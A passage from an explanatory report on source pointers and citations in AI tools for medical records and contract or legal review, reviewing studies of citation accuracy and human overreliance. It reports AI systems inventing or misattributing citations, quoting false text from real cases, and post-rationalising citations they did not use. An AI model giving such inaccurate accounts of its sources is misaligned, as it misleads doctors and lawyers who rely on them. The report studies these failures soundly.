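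Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* that tracing a vague reference takes two to five minutes per claim. One model, for example, cited a paper as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which brings up over 600 results in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A link to the right paragraph would remove that search, though the reader would still have to read the paragraph.

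Evidence so far only weakly supports the premise that people check sources when checking is easy, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked citations. Even people who do check will catch an error only if the cited passage exposes it. If a doctor opens the pointers for 30% of the wrong statements, and the passage exposes the error in 60% of those cases, the doctor catches 18% of the errors. How often the passage exposes the error depends on the kind of pointer and how the tool creates it.

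### From a file name to a quotation

The table runs from the coarsest pointers to the finest, using the liability cap in the Lindqvist agreement as the example.

| Pointer | Example | How the tool makes it | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | "Supply agreement, 2021" | Keeps the file's name with everything it takes from the file | Find the clause in 64 pages |
| Page or section | "Clause 9" | Keeps page or clause numbers when it splits the file | Read the clause |
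| Retrieved passage | A numbered extract of a paragraph or so | Numbers the passages in the prompt and tells the LLM to cite a number after each sentence | Find the relevant words in the extract |
| Matched sentence | One highlighted sentence in the agreement | Compares the finished statement with sentences in the file and picks the most similar | Judge whether the sentence supports the statement |
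| Verbatim quotation | "shall not exceed $2 million" | Tells the LLM to copy out the supporting words, then searches the file for them | Compare the quotation with the statement |

Most citations are coarse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable by Construction* that citations typically lead to a web page, a whole paper or a section of a guideline.

A tool can point to a source only if it keeps the source's label attached to the text. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 material on rare nerve and muscle diseases in two forms. When each fact came with the PubMed number of its source, every number the model cited was real and from the right field. When the model received overlapping material as plain passages, it produced no verifiable citations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceable answers require the structured database they built, but a simpler explanation is that the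 plain passages came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. A law firm would have the same problem if its software discarded page numbers when reading a scanned contract.

Finer pointers are quicker to check but show less context. A lawyer can compare "shall not exceed $2 million" with the report's $20 million in a couple of seconds. But even if the figures matched, the quotation alone would not show whether the limit covers all claims or only those for late delivery. A link that opens the agreement with the sentence highlighted shows both the exact place and the text around it.

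### How click-to-inspect finds a sentence

Parambath and colleagues built this kind of link for summaries of medical records. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolled to one highlighted sentence. The software prepares each link in five steps:

1. It keeps a record of which note each summary sentence came from, and splits that note into sentences.
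2. A model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and each sentence in the note.
4. The sentence with the highest score becomes the pointer.
5. If that score is 0.70 or more, the software classes the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise it classes the sentence as "unverified", but the clinician can still click it.

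Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and only the third reflected whether the patient was still taking the drug. "She takes warfarin" might be (3, 2, 1) and "She no longer takes warfarin" might be (3, 2, −1). Their similarity is (9 + 4 − 1) / 14, or 0.86, so the software would mark the first sentence as verified by the second. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and their meanings aren't so clear-cut, but two such sentences about the same drug still share nearly everything except the negation.

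Tests of real embedding models show the same weakness. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. Eight models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally. Cao also tested the model that click-to-inspect uses. That model picked a paraphrase over a simple negation 71.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, with three candidates that mixed negations and opposites, it picked the right one 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

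Similarity scores can also miss negation in medical phrases. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" had similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 on three embedding models, so all three would pass a threshold of 0.70. A negation can affect the score even less in a long sentence. In an example of about 45 words from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions produced 0.98.

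Changed numbers are even harder for this method to detect than negations. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) measured how sensitive all-mpnet-base-v2 is to different changes in a sentence. On the paper's scale, an unrelated sentence scored 0.98, a negation 0.14 and a changed number 0.01. The software would therefore barely distinguish a $20 million cap from a $2 million cap, or an ejection fraction of 55% from one of 35%.

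The pointer is still useful. If the summary gives Doyle's ejection fraction as 55%, the most similar sentence in the scan report is probably the one that gives it as 35%, and a doctor who clicks will see the error at once. Similarity helps find the relevant sentence but is a poor test of whether that sentence agrees with the summary. Displaying the word "verified" is dangerous if readers take it to mean that the check is done. Parambath and colleagues set the 0.70 threshold by having clinicians review matches during development, and acknowledge that they did not formally validate it.

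The system also shows only one source sentence for each summary sentence. For example, "Switched from warfarin to apixaban in February because of bleeding" might combine three sentences from a cardiologist's letter, but the clinician would see only the best match.

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface with 46 clinicians and trainees, who each spent about half an hour with summaries of two invented patients. The mean usability score was 86.25 out of 100. Participants liked being able to check the statements that mattered without losing their place, and one said that seeing the exact line made it "much easier to trust the summary". The study did not measure how long checking took, how accurate it was or whether anyone detected an error. It therefore gives some support to the premise that a located passage is easy to check, but it does not show that the passage exposes mistakes, and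 making a summary easier to trust is a drawback if its mistakes go unnoticed.

### What a pointer needs to settle a statement

A reader can accept a statement on the strength of a pointer only if five things are true:

- **The source exists.**
- **The quotation is exact**, if there is one.
- **The passage supports every part of the statement.**
- **The context does not reverse it.**
- **The record itself is right.**

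Software can look up a source to confirm that it exists and that a quotation from it is exact. Whether the quoted passage supports the claim depends on what the passage means, so deciding that takes judgement. Someone has to read beyond the passage to check its context or the record.

Models cite nonexistent sources mainly when they cite from memory. Ahmed and colleagues told three models to cite PubMed numbers for every claim about rare neuromuscular diseases, without giving them any documents. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 577 different numbers, of which 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15.3% were relevant. A doctor who confirmed that the cited papers were real would have learned very little. A document review tool can avoid citing nonexistent sources by linking only to files it has been given.

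False quotations can be attributed to real sources. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court examined a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The authorities in the brief existed, but some of the quotations were false. Searching the cited opinions for the quoted words would have exposed them.

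An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out the surrounding text. Doyle's history could quote "type 2 diabetes, diagnosed at 50" from her record, where the words appear under the heading "Family history: mother". In a contract, the sentence after a liability cap may exempt the claims a buyer is worried about.

Even a passage read in full context can be wrong or out of date, like the old note that lists Doyle's warfarin or the original notice clause in the Lindqvist agreement. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a claim that a reader can verify against its source from one that is clinically correct.

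### Early tests of citations

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, a method that uses an LLM to judge whether the web sources models cite for medical answers support those answers. Ahmed and colleagues report that 50% to 90% of responses were unsupported. Zhang and colleagues say, more cautiously, that half or more were not fully supported. The difference matters because one unsupported statement means a response is not fully supported. If each of ten statements in a response had a 93% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about half of such responses would still contain at least one unsupported statement.

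The main legal study from this period is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). Between March and May 2024, it tested three research tools that search legal sources before answering, and GPT-4 without search, on 202 questions of US law. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no sources for its main points.

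| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without search | 49% | 8% | 43% |

The last column includes plain mistakes of law as well as bad citations. But in many of the published examples, a tool cites a real case for something the court did not decide. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* as a case in which a court refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store. The trial court had refused, but the cited decision reversed that ruling. In another answer, the tool attributed the defendant company's promise about intellectual property to the court.

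Judges routinely describe arguments and earlier rulings before rejecting them, so a court opinion contains many sentences that contradict its outcome. A pointer to one of those sentences would lead to an exact passage in a real opinion but mislead the reader about what the court decided. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That promise could be true only in the sense that the linked documents were real.

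Magesh and colleagues also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it omitted pointers for the statements most likely to be wrong. A reader would then be right to treat a missing citation as a warning, but would have no link for checking the statement.

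The rates are out of date. According to LLRX, both companies have since released new products, and both disputed the findings. Serious hallucinations were rare in the leading legal system in Artificial Analysis' late-2026 benchmark, but it used different tasks and a different definition. *Farris* shows that lawyers still file real citations with false content, but one case can't establish how often newer tools produce them.

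### Quotations that cover part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues tested the finest kind of pointer, the verbatim quotation, on 14 LLMs. They used another LLM to write 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections for each question, with instructions to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a short quotation copied from a section. The researchers then counted how many claims passed each stage:

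1. The sentence makes a clinical claim that a reader could check.
2. It has a citation.
3. At least one of its quotations appears word for word in the cited section, apart from small differences in formatting or a marked gap.
4. The quotations fully support the claim without help from the rest of the section.

The table gives results for eight of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

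| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
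| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Three smaller models, including the last two in the table, often failed to supply a usable quotation. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. The other 11 models supplied verbatim quotations for over 90% of their claims, and most of their failures occurred at the last stage.

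Nearly all of that loss came from quotations that supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 645 claims. The quotations fully supported 244 of them, partly supported 399 and did not support the other two. Across all 14 models, a quotation contradicted its claim only twice in about 7,000 cases.

The most common fault was that an answer included a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time of 12 weeks. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, or extended it to more patients.

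Most of the missing support was in the sections that each model had read. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search those sections for passages that would fill the gaps. Adding these passages raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 92.8% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked that the added passages were verbatim but had no second judge confirm that each one supplied the missing detail, so the 85.1% and 92.8% may be somewhat high. Even so, the 37.1% mostly reflects poor quoting and does not mean that the other 62.9% of the claims were false.

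This was partly because the instructions asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Long claims were also harder to support fully. Claude Opus 5 fully supported 59.3% of its quoted claims when they were under 25 words and 28.1% when they were 35 words or more. Length does not explain the whole gap between models, since GPT-5.4 fully supported 81.0% and 72.1% of its claims in the same length ranges.

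The exact percentages depend on the judge, which was an LLM. It agreed with each of two human annotators on about nine in ten of 70 test cases. A second LLM judge gave similar results, but a third was stricter and rated 65.9% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims as fully supported, compared with 79.0% for the main judge. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in two repeat runs, at about 43%. In every version, there was still a gap between how often the quotes were accurate and how often they fully supported the claims.

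Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap in their own system. An LLM compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the papers they cited. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. The other 46% cited papers that were on the right topic but did not make the point. Because only 1% were contradicted, Ahmed and colleagues summarise the result as 99% agreement on support. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 99% or 53%, so a hospital comparing products should ask whether "supported" means that the source states the claim or only that it doesn't contradict it.

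Reading the cited passage may not expose an error if the passage supports only part of the sentence. A reader can tell that something is wrong when a quotation is irrelevant, but the aspirin quotation matches most of the sentence, so a busy doctor could easily accept the rest. If the 12 weeks had been wrong, the doctor could not have told from the quotation. Tools could make such gaps easier to see by putting one fact in each sentence with its own pointer, though readers would then have more pointers to check.

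Document review is probably harder than this test. Every question came from a guideline section that had the answer, and the answers were two or three sentences long. A history of Margaret Doyle would have to combine notes by different authors over eleven years, so it would more often take several passages to fully support one of its sentences.

### Support and use

Zhang and colleagues' search for missing passages showed that the models had read text that supported their claims, but could not show that they had used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source. A model that can answer without the source can write its answer first and then cite whichever passage looks suitable, which they call post-rationalisation. They found that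 up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether a model cites the passages it used. They gave a small open model a question and five numbered passages, and it answered with a citation after each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the question again. The original source was still there, so a model that cited what it had used should keep the same citation.

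In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon. The model switched its citations to the planted passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

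Khan and Bhuyan's test shows how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the model never cited those passages for those claims without the planted words. Their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful therefore goes further than the test allows. The models they tested were also far smaller than those hospitals and law firms are likely to use.

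For many checks, a reader doesn't need to know which passage the model used. If clause 9 caps liability at $2 million, a report that gives that figure is right, however the model arrived at it. Knowing which passage the model used matters more when the statement is a judgement, such as "low risk of bleeding". The doctor then wants to know what the judgement was based on, and a passage that the tool found afterwards may not have influenced it.

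Finding the passage afterwards also biases the search toward text that resembles the statement. Suppose a tool has written "Takes warfarin" and then searches all of Doyle's notes for support. The best match will probably be the old note that lists warfarin, and the tool will miss the cardiologist's letter that replaced it with apixaban. Click-to-inspect reduces this risk by searching only the note that the statement came from, though that may be the old note.

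## Whether showing the evidence improves judgement

Evidence pointers help only if readers open the evidence when it is easy to open, and reject wrong statements after seeing it. Researchers can test this by showing people AI answers with and without evidence and counting how many wrong answers they accept. Most participants in these experiments were lay people recruited online, and the texts were short. Source evidence tended to make them modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI-written explanations mostly made them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

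### Links to web pages

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave four right answers and four wrong ones. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three web links, both, or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

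| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Links alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations alone raised agreement with both. By a rough calculation from these averages, links raised d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, from about −0.3 to 0.15 and barely changed c, their threshold for accepting an answer. By the same calculation, explanations raised d′ by only about 0.2 and lowered c from −0.6 to −0.9, which means people accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

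A negative d′ means that people preferred the wrong answers to the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Even with links, participants got only 52.6% of questions right, when random guessing would have given 50%. The links reduced overreliance, but most of it remained.

The best combination also depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If those rates held for other tools, adding an explanation would produce more correct answers overall whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current tools are far more accurate than that. But this comparison gives equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong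 one, and those mistakes are rarely equally bad when reviewing a medical record or a contract.

### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Overall, participants opened a link for about 26% of the answers that had links. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked a citation for about 10% of answers.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Opening links may not have caused the difference, because participants chose whether to open them. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or may already have suspected that the answer was wrong. They also spent about twice as long on each question.

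Even participants who opened a link agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One likely reason is that the links led to whole web pages, the least specific kind of source reference. To check the claim about Brazil, a participant had to find two population figures and compare them.

Some of the benefit may not have come from reading the sources. Participants who left the links closed were still right in 24.2% of cases where the answer was wrong, compared with 19.5% when the answers had no links. The visible web addresses may have given clues, or the people who skipped the links may have differed from the rest.

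In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and talked through their thinking. The participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 tasks where ChatGPT supplied them (64%), but in four of those 30 they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. People check more when they know they are being watched, so checking rates in this and other observed studies are likely to be higher than in ordinary work.

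### Passages, full documents and explanations

The experiment by Irons and colleagues is the closest to document review, because participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from a particular document. The 162 participants, all in the US, each reviewed 15 answers from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

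Each participant had one of three aids:

- **Full article:** the original PDF, which they could search.
- **Three passages:** the paragraphs that best matched the answer by shared words.
- **LLM explanation:** a short text on why the answer was right.

Participants given passages or an explanation could not see the full article. The researchers discarded results for any article where a participant had mostly or entirely ignored the aid, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The results therefore show how evidence affects people who look at it, whereas most of Kim's participants never opened a link.

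The first three rows below are the published averages. The rest are approximations calculated from those averages, because Irons and colleagues did not report H, F, d′ or c.

| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (H) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
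| Wrong answers accepted (F) | about 26% | about 19% | about 59% |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 2.0 | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | about −0.35 | about −0.07 | about −1.15 |

The approximations follow from two equations. If 70% of the answers are right, then:

- acceptance = 0.7H + 0.3F
- accuracy = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives F = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, F is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.59. Putting F back into the first equation gives H.

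These figures treat each group as one person and assume that exactly 30% of its answers were wrong. The d′ for the explanation group is the least certain, because z changes quickly near 100%. If that group had accepted 97% of right answers instead of 98%, its d′ would be about 1.6.

Accuracy was similar with all three aids, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people given an explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, about three times the rate of people given passages. They also accepted nearly every right answer, which offset those errors. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, and barely changed their ability to tell the two apart.

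Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group did significantly worse on the wrong answers than both other groups. Participants seem not to have noticed, as their average confidence in their own judgements was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanation group trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article, but it trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group).

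### How the aids were made

The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers prompted the LLM to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they believed that an argument for the answer was an independent check. Despite its instructions, the LLM sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. An LLM with a neutral prompt would probably do less harm, so the 59% figure should not be applied to AI explanations in general.

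The passages also had a weakness, because the search that found them included the AI's answer in its query. A wrong answer therefore brought up the paragraphs that most resembled it. Participants still rejected about 81% of the wrong answers, probably because the articles did not support them. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, which no paragraph could have confirmed.

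In both experiments, the sources were mostly or wholly reliable and generally counted against the wrong answers. Neither experiment tested what happens when a genuine but outdated source supports a mistake, as the old note does in the case of Margaret Doyle's warfarin. A pointer to the source could then increase overreliance.

### When each aid is best

The best aid depends on which mistake does more harm. The approximate rates above imply the following for every 100 answers.

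| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| Right answers rejected, of 70 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 1.4 |

Compared with the full article, passages prevent about two wrong acceptances and add nearly five wrong rejections. Passages are therefore better than the full article if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times the harm of rejecting a right one. The explanation adds ten wrong acceptances and prevents five wrong rejections, so it is the best choice only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about half the harm of rejecting a right one. Between those two ratios, the full article is best. This comparison does not account for the reader's time.

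Showing source passages would clearly be the best aid for checking the liability cap in the Lindqvist agreement. Doubting a correct figure would take a lawyer an extra minute, but accepting $20 million in place of $2 million could cost the client $18 million. An explanation might be the best aid for rough subject labels on a large set of files, where a wrong label does little damage but somebody has to reread the document whenever a label is rejected.

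The thresholds rise sharply when errors are rare. Suppose only 2% of answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The full article would beat the explanation only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For passages to beat the full article, it would have to do more than about 47 times as much harm. Nearly all rejected answers would be right, so a stricter reader would mostly create unnecessary work. The harm ratio for the liability cap would still exceed both thresholds, but the ratio for many routine statements would not.

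Accuracy did not differ significantly between people shown passages and people shown the full article, so any difference between those two aids is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that people shown passages accepted fewer answers. Because d′, a measure of how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was similar for all three aids, a firm could get much of the effect of switching aids by keeping one and asking its reviewers to be stricter or more lenient.

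### Answers that combine several facts

Some of the extracted answers were single facts, such as a place, while others were lists or summaries that drew on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues compared the two types in an exploratory analysis, which the experiment was not designed around.

For single facts, the type of aid made no measurable difference to accuracy. For combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. People accepted combined answers most often with an explanation and least often with passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who could not confirm the whole answer from three paragraphs preferred to reject it.

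This complicates the concern that readers who see support for part of a claim will accept the rest, because the participants with passages seem to have tended to reject such claims. But they had no patients waiting and could reject an answer with one click. A doctor who rejects a line of Doyle's history has to find the correct information, so the same gap in support might lead the doctor to accept the line instead.

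Reports on contracts contain many statements that combine information from different passages. Suppose the Lindqvist report correctly stated, "Either side may leave on 180 days' notice, and Harrow may also leave if Lindqvist changes owner." The first half comes from the second amendment and the second half from clause 14.2. A tool that showed only the three best matches might return the amendment, the old notice clause and the definition of "notice". The lawyer would then have to go back to the agreement to confirm the part about a change of owner, which matters most to a buyer. Passages are quicker for checking a figure or a date, but for a statement like this the tool should also offer the full document.

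### Evidence in the same window

If people skip sources because links take them elsewhere, putting the evidence on the same screen should help. Warren and colleagues tried this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw one of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and had five minutes per claim.

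About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This rate is much higher than Kim's, probably in part because the documents were easier to access. But the task also encouraged checking. Participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and after each claim they had to say what information they had used. Kim's participants only had to answer a question. Doyle's doctor is in a similar position to Kim's participants, because the doctor's aim is to treat pneumonia and checking the history is one step towards that.

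Participants could tell right AI verdicts from wrong ones to some extent (d′ of about 1). They used 73.4% of the right verdicts but also 35.7% of the wrong ones, even though the evidence was one click away. Their alternative was to do more research, so declining a right verdict caused a delay without being a final mistake.

Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. It found no clear effect from adding explanations. Participants used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations greatly increased the acceptance of wrong answers. People in that experiment had only the explanation, whereas the explanations here referred to specific parts of documents that readers could look at.

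Explanations reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could with a long medical record, where a doctor who stops at the explanation may miss a letter that contradicts it.

### Less trust without more editing

More detailed evidence can also make people warier without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers and engineers at NASA were asked to edit two drafts, each about 300 words long, that an LLM had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. In the ordinary version, clicking on a sentence in the chatbot's reply showed the exact source text. The PaperTrail version split each reply into separate claims, matched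 them to claims in the papers, and marked those without support.

Participants trusted the LLM less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary version (4.22), but they did not edit the drafts more. On a scale where 1 means they left the text unchanged, the drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust is not enough to change behaviour when people are short of time and the interface is demanding. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and a reply to a new question took about 90 seconds.

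This is weak evidence about overreliance because the researchers measured how much text people changed, and someone who checks every claim and finds nothing wrong will change very little. The new evidence was attached to the chatbot's replies, but the measurements came from a separate draft. The ordinary version already had precise source pointers, so the study compares two ways of showing evidence and cannot show whether providing evidence is better than providing none.

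It does give reason for caution about how vendors test their products. A hospital can't infer from a drop in reported trust that doctors now check more carefully, or from a rise that the pointers work.

### Why a passage works differently from an explanation

Irons and colleagues draw on older automation research, which separates tools that gather information from tools that recommend a decision. People who use tools that recommend decisions tend to become less engaged and less able to spot failures. A retrieved passage counts as gathered information. It lets the lawyer compare the LLM's report with clause 9 itself, which caps liability at $2 million. The research on recommendations applies to explanations. If an LLM has misread the cap as $20 million, its explanation may simply repeat that figure and add that such limits are common. The lawyer then has no contract text to check either statement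 against.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this distinction by showing people different parts of the same AI's work. Online participants judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and produced a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers tested ten versions of the assistant that revealed more or less of this work, using sentences where the assistant had low confidence.

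Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no harm even though the AI that chose the quotations had reached the wrong conclusion. Showing the assistant's explanations, verdicts and confidence scores led to overreliance. The "verified" label in click-to-inspect may carry the same risk, because it also gives readers a judgement to copy.

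However, Jain and colleagues found that as participants became better at the task with practice, even the evidence-only version stopped helping, and the versions that showed more of the AI's opinion became harmful. A lawyer who has reviewed hundreds of supply agreements might therefore gain less accuracy from pointers than a beginner would. The pointers could still save time, since even an experienced lawyer does not know which page of a new contract contains the liability cap.

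Explanations can also reduce overreliance if they make a mistake easy to see. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave the figures as 213 million out of about 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred by chance on three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

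A small experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) had a similar result. Thirty-one people judged an AI's proposed route through a difficult maze. When the route was wrong, one group saw an explanation that stopped after the route crossed a wall, and the other saw the crossing highlighted in blue. The group that saw the highlighting overrelied less on the AI.

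Whether an aid helps may therefore depend on how easily it lets the reader see an error. A pointer to the scan report puts "35%" beside the summary's "55%", which makes the error about as easy to see as a route that goes through a wall. A six-page letter that mentions the scan on page four is evidence too, but a busy doctor could open it and still miss the figure. This may be why opening whole web pages helped Kim's participants so little, while most people given three short paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment caught the mistakes. The two experiments also had different questions and error rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

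### Tests with clinicians and lawyers

No published trial appears to have compared how many errors practising clinicians or lawyers catch in the same AI output with and without evidence pointers. Research on legal AI is thin in general. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the published evaluations and concludes that lawyers cannot learn from a handful of academic studies what a tool can do on the matter at hand.

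The closest legal experiment is reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the last payment was recent enough for the creditor to sue. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects.

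One AI assistant reads filings that average about 55 pages and recommends whether a case meets each requirement. Every recommendation cites short quotations or tables, which the assistant highlights in the original document. It selects the quotations first and writes the recommendation from them, rather than looking for citations to support an answer it has already written.

In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by as much as 62%. The students worked with real files and caught most of the mistakes the assistant itself made. This encouraging result suggests that people with some legal training can use cited recommendations without following them blindly.

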